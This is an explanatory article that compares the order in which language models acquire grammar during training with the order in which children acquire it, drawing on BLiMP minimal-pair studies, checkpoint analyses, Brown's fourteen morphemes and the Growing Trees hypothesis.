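# Do language models acquire grammar in human developmental order during training?

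## What the question asks and how it is tested

Children learn grammar in a fairly regular order. Simple sentences such as "The boy sang" come early, questions come later, and sentences with another clause nested inside them, such as "The boy that I saw sang", come later still. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn grammar gradually as they train on text. Researchers can save copies of a model at different points in training and test each one to see whether the model learns grammar in the same order as children.

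Language models acquire much of their grammar in the same order as one another, even when they differ in size and training text. The evidence that children follow a similar order comes from very few items. One comparison of 48 models with 54 children, for example, could use only three kinds of sentence. Neither finding yet lets anyone predict when in training a new capability will appear.

Linguists have long argued over whether children need inborn, language-specific knowledge to learn grammar. Ordinary language models have no such knowledge built in, and *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) suggests that studying how they learn could help settle the dispute. AI safety researchers have a different interest, which is predicting what a model in training is about to learn.

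### Training, tokens and checkpoints

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its internal values, called parameters, start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. At each step, the training software feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The text has no labels for grammatical features such as plurals or relative clauses, so the model acquires grammar only to the extent that grammar helps it predict text.

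Perplexity tracks overall progress. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

where *n* is the number of tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens at every point would have a perplexity of 50. The measure is too coarse to show which parts of grammar a model has learned. When Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, retrained small networks on growing amounts of Wikipedia, average perplexity fell from 595 with 125,000 tokens of training text to 53 with 64 million, while scores on different points of grammar rose at very different rates.

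To see those differences, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Evanson and colleagues tested theirs every 100 steps of about 8,000 tokens each. Other researchers use models whose developers publish the checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, has 154 checkpoints for each model, spread over training on 300 billion tokens.

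The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell when a model learns a skill. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models begin to favour correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love", by about 100 million tokens. They could not check when this happens in OLMo 3, a newer open model, because its developers had released no checkpoints that early. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sampled several model families about every 20 billion tokens, so any two skills that appear within the first 20 billion tokens look simultaneous. The rule for when a skill counts as learned can also change the order in which skills appear to be learned.

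### Minimal pairs

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical works badly. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model that has full command of sentence structure but fails to answer because its training text never contained the word "grammatical". Most researchers therefore compare probabilities. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) sets the standard that in a minimal pair, which is two closely matched sentences, the grammatical one should be more probable. Researchers do not expect the ungrammatical sentence to have a probability of zero, since a useful model has to cope with errors.

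Misra (2022) uses *minicons*, a software library for such tests, to score two sentences with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The grammatical sentence is "The key to the cabinet is on the table," and the ungrammatical one is "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." The software takes the logarithm of each token's probability, given the tokens before it. In the grammatical sentence, "key" scores −7.18, "to" −1.40, "the" −2.61 and "cabinet" −10.56. A score of −1.40 means a probability of about 25%, and −10.56 means about one in 39,000. Averaged over all tokens, the grammatical sentence scores −4.219 and the ungrammatical one −4.223. GPT-2 passes the test because the grammatical sentence's average is closer to zero, by 0.004.

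Much of the penalty in this example comes from "cabinet", an unlikely word that both sentences contain. Pairing the sentences largely cancels such shared penalties and leaves the effect of the grammatical change. Some researchers, including Evanson and colleagues, sum the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which can change which sentence scores higher when one has more tokens.

A narrow win on one pair means little, so researchers test the same point with many pairs and report the percentage that the model wins. A model without relevant knowledge wins about half of them by luck, and over 1,000 independent pairs, luck alone rarely puts the score outside 47 to 53%. A score far below 50% suggests a systematic bias. Early in training, the GPT-2 models of Evanson and colleagues favoured plural verbs, so their accuracy rose sharply on pairs where the plural was correct and fell on pairs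 where the singular was correct.

The standard English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt and colleagues generated it from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 broad phenomena. The table shows five of these, with the percentage of pairs that GPT-2 and individual human judges got right.

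| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Negative polarity items (words like "ever", which need a negation or something similar) | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
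| Island effects (limits on what a question can pull out of a phrase) | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |

Across all of BLiMP, individual judges agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and a majority vote of twenty judges agreed 96.4% of the time. Newer models make most of their gains early in training, so studies of the order in which they acquire grammar need to look near the start. In *CxMP* (2026), two OLMo 2 models scored roughly 80% on BLiMP by about 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two afterwards.

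### Whether a win shows grammar

Probability and grammaticality are different things. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable sentence when Chomsky coined it, yet English speakers accept its structure. Hu and colleagues make the relation explicit. They treat the probability of a sentence *s* as a sum over the messages *m* that a speaker might want to convey, and over *g*, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker slips:

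P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

If both sentences of a pair convey the same message, P(*m*) affects them equally and the remaining difference reflects grammar. If the messages differ, the more likely message can decide the result. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", plausibly because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Failure on that pair is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned agreement.

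The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. If probability reflected grammar, they argue, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues looked for such a cut-off and did not find one. The models they tested gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs, but when the researchers pooled the sentences without pairing, separation never rose above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their formula predicts this, because unpaired sentences express messages that differ widely in probability. This is a good reason to test with pairs, but it does not establish that a model uses a grammatical rule to tell the two sentences apart.

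A model can also pick the grammatical sentence in a pair by using shallower regularities. A simple statistical model that uses only five-word sequences scored 61.2% on BLiMP. GPT-2's score on subject–verb agreement fell 22 points when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake". On sentences with question words, the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly detected when a necessary gap was missing but failed to detect a gap that should not have been there, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule. Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a good score as proof of human-like knowledge. This matters for acquisition orders because the checkpoint at which a score rises may be when the model learns a shortcut, and it may learn the rule later or never.

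The test sentences have also drawn criticism. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences that vary little in structure and often have odd meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged the odd meanings but argued that they affect both sentences in a pair equally. Vocabulary is a harder problem for comparisons with children. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks have limits for models trained on speech to children, which uses different words from general text. A model may therefore score low because it doesn't know a noun, even if it has learned the grammar being tested.

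### Four claims that need different evidence

The statement that models learn grammar "like children" can cover four claims, and evidence for one of them often gets counted towards another.

The weakest claim is that models learn grammar in the same order as each other. To test it, researchers train several models with different random starting values, designs and training text, then correlate their results. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, describe each checkpoint by its accuracy on each of the 67 BLiMP test sets and correlate these lists between models. The correlation between two sizes of GPT-2 was above 0.9. This comparison includes no data from children, so even a very high correlation can't show whether models learn grammar in the human order.

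To show that the models' shared order is also the human one, researchers must test the same structures in models and children, use a comparable criterion for when a structure is learned, and include enough structures that a match is unlikely by chance. Evanson and colleagues compared three structures, and 46 of their 48 models learned them in the same order as children. Three structures have only six possible orders, so a learner whose order was unrelated to the children's would match it one time in six. The paper gives the probability of 46 matches as one-sixth to the power of 46, which assumes that the models are independent. But the same paper shows that the models tend to share an order, and if they do, the 46 matches are little more evidence than a single match.

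Even if models and children acquired many structures in the same order, the causes could differ. Simple sentences are both more frequent and less complex than nested ones, and either property could explain why a learner acquires them first. Separating the two explanations requires intervention, such as changing how often a structure occurs in the training text and checking whether the model learns it earlier or later relative to other structures. Researchers can also intervene on the model itself. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training as well as finished models, describes an experiment in which researchers shifted when internal syntactic structure forms and confirmed that its onset caused a later jump in grammatical ability. Researchers cannot run equivalent experiments on children, so they have to infer the causes of the human order from observation and from differences between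 languages.

Forecasting is a different task. It requires predicting when a skill will emerge before it does, then checking the prediction against the point in training at which it emerges. A stable order is not enough for this, because it does not show how much training separates one skill from the next. Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, but the amount of training at which a given skill emerged varied from model to model.

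Developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms inside a model during training, is relevant to forecasting. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set it out in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023). LessWrong's *Developmental Interpretability* page lists detecting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities among the programme's aims, and a skill that reliably came just before such a capability could serve as a warning. However, a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the programme's primary goal as explanation, not prediction.

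### Production, preference and age

Researchers mostly score children on what they say and models on which sentence they assign a higher probability. Evanson and colleagues used data from 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. A structure counted as learned if it appeared in a recording of the child's speech at home, and the recordings averaged 151 utterances. For relative clauses, the child had to produce one, while the English-language model had to assign a higher probability to the correct verb form in a sentence that already contained one.

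These criteria can make children's grammar look late and models' grammar look early. A child who uses a structure once in 150 utterances on average will produce none in more than a third of 150-utterance recordings, so rare structures look late. A model can pass on a difference as small as 0.004. Infant studies offer measures closer to the tests used on models, because infants' gaze and sucking rate change when speech surprises them, but the results are noisy and patchy. Testing models on production is also hard because, as Shirin Abkenar and colleagues note, early checkpoints can hardly follow a prompt.

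Age is also difficult to compare because it has no fixed equivalent in training tokens. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates that a child receives about 50 million words of input by the age of five, or 10 million a year. At that rate, and counting a token as a word, Pythia's 300 billion tokens equal 30,000 years of input. The models begin to favour correct word forms within the equivalent of ten years and level off between 100 and 1,000 years.

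Smaller models can be trained on input closer to a child's, but differences remain. BabyLM, a yearly research challenge, limits training text to amounts that a child might plausibly encounter. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses a BabyLM model trained on 100 million words, roughly the input of an English-speaking child up to the age of 12, with checkpoints from the first million words onward. But Bazin and colleagues point out that many such models go through their text up to ten times, whereas a child hears each utterance once. The challenge's organisers answered that people can go back to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for this defence. Much of the training text is also not speech addressed to children.

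Training steps and tokens are poor measures of progress even for comparing models with each other, because some models learn faster than others. Choshen and colleagues therefore compared models at equal perplexity. Researchers can't measure a two-year-old's perplexity, so studies that compare models with children look at the order of acquisition rather than its timing.

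## Observations of children: the order in which a first language's grammar appears

The best-known order of acquisition in children, from 1973, ranks 14 small pieces of English grammar, such as plural -s. Evanson and colleagues compared their models with a newer order, from 2021, which ranks whole sentence types in Hebrew. Both orders are largely consistent across children, although children reach each point at very different ages. Researchers still disagree about what causes these orders.

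Both orders belong to a broader sequence. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *First Language Acquisition*, children typically say single words from about 9 to 18 months and two-word "mini-sentences" from 18 to 24 months. Longer sentences follow, but at first they mostly lack grammatical words and endings, as in "Daddy go work". Children begin to add the missing words and endings from about 30 months.

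### Fourteen English morphemes

Roger Brown's *A First Language* (1973) describes a study of three children, whom he called Adam, Eve and Sarah. Brown, Cazden and Bellugi-Klima describe Eve as a graduate student's daughter, Adam as a minister's son and Sarah as a clerk's daughter. In the early 1960s, the team recorded at least two hours of each child's speech at home every month. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still use the transcripts, which are now in CHILDES, a public database of child speech.

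Brown tracked 14 grammatical morphemes, small units that carry grammatical meaning, such as past -ed or the article "the". He chose ones that children use often and that have clear obligatory contexts, places where adult grammar requires them. He counted a morpheme as acquired once the child supplied it in 90% of its obligatory contexts in three successive two-hour samples. He chose a high threshold because a long time can pass between a child's first use of a morpheme and reliable use.

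The following made-up example shows how to score plural -s.

| The child says | Does adult grammar require plural -s? | Does the child supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Two shoe." | Yes, after "two" | No |
| "Want more cookies." | Yes, after "more" | Yes |
| "My ball." (holding one ball) | No | Not scored |
| "Three dogs!" | Yes, after "three" | Yes |
| "Those blocks fall." | Yes, after "those" | Yes |

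The child supplies the plural in three of four obligatory contexts, or 75%, short of the required 90%. A real sample would contain many more contexts, and the researcher would score the utterances again for each other morpheme. For instance, if the blocks were falling as the child spoke, the last utterance also lacks "are" and "-ing". The method ignores overuse, so saying "one shoes" would not lower the child's score, because "one" does not require a plural.

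The three children Brown studied met the criterion in nearly the same order. The table gives the average order, and most of the examples come from ASHA, the American association for speech and language specialists.

| Order | Morpheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present progressive -ing | Doggie jumping. |
| 2 | in | Juice in cup. |
| 3 | on | Book on table. |
| 4 | Regular plural -s | Daddy have tools. |
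| 5 | Irregular past | Doggie ate bone. |
| 6 | Possessive -'s | Jake's apple. |
| 7 | "Be" as main verb, where it cannot contract | This is mine. |
| 8 | Articles | A red apple. |
| 9 | Regular past -ed | He jumped high. |
| 10 | Regular third person -s | Susie drinks. |
| 11 | Irregular third person | Kitty has a toy. |
| 12 | "Be" as helping verb, where it cannot contract | Are you thirsty? |
| 13 | "Be" as main verb, where it can contract | It's cold outside. |
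| 14 | "Be" as helping verb, where it can contract | Mommy's crying. |

Brown's order came from only three children, but a second study soon supported it. De Villiers and de Villiers (1973), in *A cross-sectional study of the acquisition of grammatical morphemes in child speech*, took speech samples from 21 children aged 16 to 40 months. They compared children at different levels instead of following each child over time, and inferred that the morphemes more children had mastered are acquired earlier. They ranked the 14 morphemes by two criteria, and both rankings correlated very highly with Brown's. The rank correlation is 0.95 for the five regular suffixes in the list, for which both sets of ranks appear below.

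De Villiers and de Villiers also found that the average length of a child's utterances predicted which morphemes the child used correctly, and that the child's age added nothing to the prediction. Part of this link is automatic because Brown's measure of length counts morphemes, so a child's utterances get longer when the child starts adding -s and -ed.

### What sets the order of the morphemes

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for this order: how often children hear a morpheme, how complex its meaning is, how complex its grammar is, and how easy it is to hear. Gathercole and Hoff, in *Input and the Acquisition of Language*, connect frequency to the dispute over inborn knowledge. Many who believe in such knowledge hold that the speech children hear has little effect on the order or speed of acquisition. Their opponents argue that children work out grammar from patterns in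 that speech, which would give frequency a larger role.

Brown concluded that the complexity of a morpheme's meaning and grammar influenced the order and that its frequency in parents' speech did not. De Villiers and de Villiers reached the same conclusion. For example, third person -s depends on both tense and the number of the subject, while plural -s depends only on number, so third person -s should appear later, and it does. But morphemes with more complex meanings also tend to need more complex grammar, and neither study could separate the effects of the two.

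Later analyses challenged the conclusion about frequency. Moerk (1980), in *Relationships between parental input frequencies and children's language acquisition*, reanalysed Brown's data and found that how often parents used a morpheme was highly related to the age at which children mastered it in all three families. Warlaumont and Jarmulowicz (2012), in *Caregivers' suffix frequencies and suffix acquisition*, point out that more frequent morphemes tended to come earlier in all three studies. None of the correlations was statistically significant, which they attribute to the small number of morphemes. All three studies measured parental speech in Brown's three families, so de Villiers and de Villiers compared their 21 children with other children's parents.

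Warlaumont and Jarmulowicz then used 217 transcripts from CHILDES, containing 175,265 words of mothers' speech. The table shows the two human orders alongside their figures for 68 typically developing American children aged about two and a half.

| Suffix | Rank in Brown | Rank in de Villiers and de Villiers | Mothers' uses per 1,000 words | Children who used it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
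| Progressive -ing | 2.33 | 2 | 8.6 | 76% |
| Plural -s | 3.00 | 2 | 24.9 | 97% |
| Possessive -'s | 6.33 | 7 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Past -ed | 9.00 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 46% |
| Third person -s | 9.66 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 68% |

The correlation between a mother's frequency of use of the five suffixes and Brown's ranks averaged around −0.5 in the American recordings and −0.7 in a smaller British set, meaning that more frequent suffixes tend to come earlier. These averages differed from zero with high statistical significance, but the test treats the mothers as the sample. It shows that English-speaking mothers use suffixes at similar rates, which is unsurprising, and the correlation still rests on five suffixes. The averages in the table give a correlation of −0.54, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would give one at least that strong, in either direction, about a third of the time.

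Individual morphemes show that frequency cannot fully explain the order of acquisition. Mothers use third person -s ten times as often as possessive -'s, yet the possessive comes earlier in both orders. "The" and "a" are among the most common words in English, but articles come eighth.

Sound alone cannot explain the order either. The plural, possessive and third person endings sound the same, but children master them fourth, sixth and tenth. Sound may still play a part, because children master "be" earlier where it cannot contract. As a main verb, it comes seventh in sentences such as "This is mine" and thirteenth where adults can shorten it to a single consonant, as in "It's cold outside", although it has the same meaning in both.

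The clearest evidence that frequency matters comes from children who learn two languages. Warlaumont and Jarmulowicz cite a study by Nicoladis, Palmer and Marentette of children learning English and French. A larger share of verbs have a regular past tense in French than in English, and the children tended to be more accurate on regular verbs in French and on irregular verbs in English. Maturity cannot explain the difference, because each child is equally mature in both languages. However, the result concerns accuracy rather than order, and the two languages differ in more than frequency.

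The order depends on the criterion for acquisition, as the last column of the table shows. The possessive comes third of the five suffixes under Brown's 90% rule, but it would come last if a single use were enough. Children have few occasions to use a possessive in a play session, so a single-use criterion makes it look late even if they reliably use it whenever they need it.

### Sentence types and the Growing Trees hypothesis

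Brown's morphemes are mostly endings and short words, and they reveal little about how children learn to form questions or nested sentences. Friedmann and Reznick (2021) studied these structures in Hebrew in *Stages rather than ages in the acquisition of movement structures*. They asked 60 children, aged two years two months to three years ten months, to repeat 80 sentences each. They also analysed 27,696 clauses of spontaneous speech from 61 other children, 56 of them sampled once and five recorded repeatedly.

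In the 56 single samples, a structure counted as acquired if the child used it at least once. The children fell into four groups:

- 6 used none of the structures.
- 7 used only simple sentences with a subject and a verb.
- 9 also asked questions with words such as "what" and "where".
- 34 also used relative clauses, embedded clauses ("I think that…") or topicalisation, which moves an object to the front ("That ice cream, the girl ate").

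Only one of the 56 broke the pattern, with relative clauses in the sample but no questions. A pattern in which having a later skill implies having all the earlier ones is called a Guttman scale. Three skills can be present or absent in eight combinations, and only four of these fit such a scale. Researchers can therefore establish an order without relying on age, which predicted little here. One child asked questions at 18 months, while another still used only simple sentences at 26 months. Evanson and colleagues took their human data from these samples, which they describe as covering 54 children and 11 phenomena.

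Friedmann, working with Adriana Belletti and Luigi Rizzi, explains this order with the Growing Trees hypothesis. Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree. The verb sits at the bottom, with tense and agreement above it. At the top is a region called the left periphery, which holds material that comes at the start of a clause, such as question words. According to the hypothesis, children gain access to the tree from the bottom up as they mature, in three stages:

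1. The verb and tense layers allow simple sentences.
2. The lower part of the left periphery allows most questions, and adverbs at the start of a sentence, as in "Now I will take this fish".
3. The upper part allows relative clauses, embedded clauses, topicalisation and questions with "why".

The hypothesis explains why children begin to use topicalisation and embedded statements at the same stage, since on this analysis both require the top of the syntactic tree. The grouping is otherwise puzzling, because topicalisation moves a phrase to the front without requiring an embedded clause, and embedding a statement requires no such movement.

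It also led to a new prediction, that children should start using "why" later than other question words. In Hebrew, "why" normally comes before a topicalised phrase, while "who" comes after it, which suggests that "why" sits higher in the tree. In the samples, 17 children asked "why" questions, and all of them already used embedded clauses. No child in the first two stages asked one. This is unlikely to be because "why" questions are rare, since a child in the third stage could ask them very often. One child, Leor, asked 64 in a single recording at two years eleven months. But "why" questions are about reasons, which may be harder for a toddler to think about than people or places, so meaning could also explain the result.

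The single-use criterion is a weakness, as it was for the English possessive, because it can make common structures seem to come before rare ones even if children acquired them together.

Friedmann and Reznick's repetition task avoids this problem because the researchers choose the sentences. A child passed a sentence type by repeating at least 80% of its sentences correctly. Four children passed none, and 21 passed only simple sentences. Another 27 also passed relative clauses and topicalisation, and 8 passed all of these plus sentences with the verb moved in front of the subject. Every child fitted this order. However, the task included no questions, so the evidence that questions come before relative clauses is from spontaneous speech alone. The best evidence comes from two children, Hagar and Leor, whom researchers recorded 114 and 79 times. Both asked questions before they produced relative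 clauses, and with so many recordings, the absence of a structure from one sample matters much less.

### The case for early questions and complementisers

The linguists Núria Bosch and Theresa Biberauer defend a Neo-Emergentist account, a rival to Growing Trees. It holds that children start with a few broad categories, rather than an innate detailed tree, and divide those categories into finer ones as they learn. Their account concerns how fine-grained a child's tree is at the start, while Growing Trees concerns how tall it is. A coarse tree could include a top from the beginning, so some questions could appear as early as simple sentences.

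In *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025) derived predictions from both accounts to test Italian language models. The table shows the stage at which each account predicts a structure will appear.

| Structure | Growing Trees | Neo-Emergentist |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subject–verb sentences | 1 | 1 |
| Questions with "who" or "what" | 2 | 1 |
| Yes/no questions | 2 | 1 |
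| Adverbs at the start of a sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Illocutionary complementisers | 3 | 1 |
| Questions with "why" | 3 | 2 |
| Topicalisation | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded clauses with "that" or "if" | 3 | 2 |
| Relative clauses on the subject | 3 | 2 |

Despite their different stage numbers, both accounts expect "who" and "what" questions before relative clauses. They disagree about whether simple sentences come before questions, and about when illocutionary complementisers appear. A complementiser is a word such as "that" which introduces a clause. In Spanish and Catalan, the word for "that" can also open a main clause and signal what the speaker is doing, as in Spanish "¡Que vienen!", roughly "They're coming, I tell you!" Growing Trees places such words at the top of the syntactic tree, so it predicts that they appear late.

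Bosch (2023) argues the opposite in *Not all complementisers are late*, using data from Catalan and Spanish. Rossi and colleagues cite further data from Italian, German and Dutch, in which questions and other basic structures of the left periphery appear early. Finer distinctions, such as several topics in one sentence, appear only when utterances average about 2.5 words, or later. However, Bosch (2024) acknowledges that data from Brazilian Portuguese support the order Friedmann and colleagues reported for Hebrew, and Rossi and colleagues add that researchers have extended the approach to Italian and English.

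The conflict comes partly from method. The Neo-Emergentist studies define early and late by average utterance length, while Growing Trees compares which structures each child has. Supporters of Growing Trees object that children develop at speeds too different for average length to reveal the order. As Rossi and colleagues note, linguists also dispute whether some constructions involve the top of the tree, and an early complementiser counts against Growing Trees only if it involves that part. A child might also have memorised "que" as part of a fixed phrase.

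The Neo-Emergentist predictions are also less settled. The account has no explicit list of sentence types, so Rossi and colleagues adapted the Growing Trees list. They count topicalisation among the early structures in their summary but place it in the second stage in their table. In a third family of theories, which Bosch (2025) calls inward maturation, the top of the tree also emerges early.

The safest part of the human order to compare models against is therefore that questions come before relative clauses. A model that learns simple sentences before questions matches Growing Trees but not necessarily the human order, because researchers still dispute whether children learn simple sentences first.

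### Variation between children and languages

Children differ far more in how fast they acquire grammar than in the order they acquire it. *The acquisition of grammatical morphemes in children with Down's syndrome* gives typical age ranges of 28 to 46 months for articles and 26 to 48 months for regular past tense forms. Warlaumont and Jarmulowicz found a similar contrast in late talkers, who have unusually small vocabularies at age two. At three and a half, 98% of late talkers used plural -s at least once, 77% used -ing, 70% third person -s, 36% past -ed and 9% the possessive. These figures are almost the same as those for typical children a year younger, in the table of suffixes above, so the late talkers were acquiring the suffixes in the same order about a year late.

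Children with specific language impairment, who have trouble with language despite normal hearing and non-verbal intelligence, also find plural -s easier than past -ed and third person -s. The two harder endings are again the ones that typically developing children learn later.

The orders are less reliable in their details. In Brown's study, past -ed and third person -s have average ranks of 9.00 and 9.66, and de Villiers and de Villiers found them tied. Which of the two a model learns first should therefore count for little when comparing it with children. The same applies to the order within each stage of Growing Trees. Researchers repeatedly recorded nine Hebrew-speaking children. Three asked yes/no questions before questions with words like "what", three did the reverse, and three began both at once. All nine began both kinds within six weeks.

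The order also depends on the language. English third person -s comes tenth of Brown's 14 morphemes, so English-speaking children leave out subject–verb agreement for a long time. The Hebrew-speaking children in the Growing Trees samples made no errors of number agreement when the subject came before the verb, even in the earliest stage. Ten of them made errors of gender agreement, perhaps because children must learn the gender of each noun separately. A model that learns agreement early could therefore match children learning one language but not those learning another. Even within English, people learning it as a second language follow a somewhat different order from Brown's, which describes first-language learners.

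### Understanding and speaking

All of these orders are based on what children say or can repeat, and children often know something about grammar before they use it. Evanson and colleagues cite experiments in which infants who could not yet speak detected violations of linguistic patterns, and others in which infants told grammatical words from words such as nouns and verbs. Children may not use articles reliably until two or three years later. But these experiments give an earlier date for a simpler kind of knowledge, since telling "the" apart from a noun is much easier than knowing when to use it.

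Tests of understanding can also overestimate what children know. Children between one and a half and two tend to put a small object inside any container they are given, whatever the instruction. If an adult asks a child to put a mouse "in" a box, the child will seem to understand the preposition. Asking for the mouse "on" the box can reveal the error, because a child who is not relying on the preposition is likely to put the mouse inside again.

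For some sentences, understanding comes later than first use in speech. Friedmann and Reznick found relative clauses in spontaneous speech from two and a half years of age. But Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi (2008) found in *Relativized relatives* that young children struggle to understand some object relatives, in which the noun is the object of the clause that follows it. The difficulty depends on how similar that noun is to the subject it has moved across. "The boy that the grandmother hugs" is hard because "the boy" and "the grandmother" are both full noun phrases, and Hebrew-speaking children have trouble with such sentences until about age six.

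The recordings fit this result. The children said things like "I will take another shape that I want", with a pronoun as the subject of the relative clause. In Friedmann and Reznick's data, no relative clause, question or topicalised sentence moved one full noun phrase across another until the age of five years eight months. Different kinds of relative clause therefore appear at different ages, and whether a model appears to follow the human order can depend on which kind its test sentences contain.

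## Checkpoint observations: whether models share an order with each other

Comparing models with children makes sense only if models acquire grammar in a consistent order. If a model learned questions before relative clauses in one training run and after them in the next, a match with children could easily be luck. Checkpoint studies show that models at the same stage of training tend to do well and badly on the same parts of grammar. It is less clear that they acquire those parts in the same order, because the order depends on the criterion for acquisition, and models never meet the usual criteria for some parts of grammar.

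### The same strengths and weaknesses

Choshen and colleagues trained four copies of a small GPT-2 with 4 layers, which differed only in their random starting values, and a larger GPT-2 with 12 layers. The training text was about 3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. The researchers call a checkpoint's 67 BLiMP accuracies its performance vector:

pv(*L*, *t*) = [acc(*L*, *t*, set 1), …, acc(*L*, *t*, set 67)]

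where *L* is the model and *t* is the point in training. A high correlation between two vectors means that the models find the same sets easy and the same sets hard, even if one model is better overall. Average accuracy cannot show this. One model could do well on agreement and badly on questions, another could do the reverse, and both could average 70%.

The correlation among the four copies was zero before training. It was very high by 10,000 steps, when the models still predicted text poorly, and stayed high afterwards. Training other copies on film subtitles, news or web pages changed the vectors more than changing the starting values did, but this effect shrank during training.

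The two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 throughout training when compared at equal perplexity. They also tended to get the same individual pairs right, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Transformer-XL, a different design, divides text into different tokens, so its perplexity can't be compared with GPT-2's. Its curves looked similar, but it never improved on some sets, including determiner–noun agreement.

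The small GPT-2 also correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with finished models trained by other researchers, including a large GPT-2, a Transformer-XL and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text one word at a time). It resembled the LSTM most and the large GPT-2 least, so a shared design does not explain the similarity. As the small GPT-2 trained, its correlation with another model tended to peak when the two had about the same average accuracy. Choshen and colleagues conclude that learning runs roughly along a single dimension, so that a model's average score indicates which parts of grammar it has learned. However, the small model's average never exceeded 67%, so its training covers only the lower part of that dimension.

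To check whether these correlations arise simply because some BLiMP sets are easy for any learner, the researchers compared the small GPT-2 with 5-gram models, which predict each word from counts of five-word sequences. The correlation was not high when GPT-2 and a 5-gram model had the same average accuracy, and it did not peak at that point. The easiness of some sets therefore does not fully explain the similarity between neural models.

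GPT-2's vector also became more like that of BLiMP's human judges during training, but the correlation levelled off below 0.5. The judges were adults, so the correlation reflects which sentences people find hard to judge, not the order in which children learn grammar.

### Early success without word order

A model can do well on some BLiMP sets before it has learned any grammar. Choshen and colleagues scored a model that uses only word frequency. It got every pair right in 7 of the 67 sets, 98.1% of pairs right in another, and every pair wrong in 8. One of the easy sets concerns reflexive pronouns such as "himself". The right answer always contains an ordinary subject pronoun such as "he", so a model that always scores "he" above "himself" gets a perfect score.

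From the start, the small GPT-2 did well on 6 of the 8 sets where word frequency predicts the right answer. It also did well on 4 of the 8 where frequency predicts the wrong one, so it was already using more than frequency. On 3 others, it began at 0% and later improved.

To find out what else the small GPT-2 was using, the researchers built two limited versions of it. One averages over all the preceding words regardless of their order, and the other does the same with only the last five words. Early in training, the normal model's vector resembled those of the limited versions more than those of n-gram models, which predict a word from the exact sequence of words before it. Later, it resembled the n-gram models' vectors more, especially that of the bigram model, which uses only the previous word. GPT-2's similarity to all the n-gram models then declined as it came to rely on more distant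 context. Sentence length and the depth of a sentence's structure both predicted poorly which sets the model did poorly on, although depth was the better predictor by the end.

The earliest entries in a model's order may therefore reflect word choice, with grammar coming later. GPT-2's accuracy on the reflexive set started high and then fell, which may mean that the model stopped relying on a shortcut that happened to give the right answers, rather than that it forgot a rule it had learned.

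### From scores to acquisition dates

The human orders in Brown's study and in the Growing Trees research come from deciding whether each child has met a criterion for each structure, but a performance vector contains no such decisions. Suppose two models score 100%, 60% and 20% on three test sets at every checkpoint. Their vectors correlate perfectly throughout training, even though neither model improves. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A model that scores 90%, 70% and 50% correlates perfectly with one that scores 70%, 60% and 50%, but only the first exceeds 80% on any test set.

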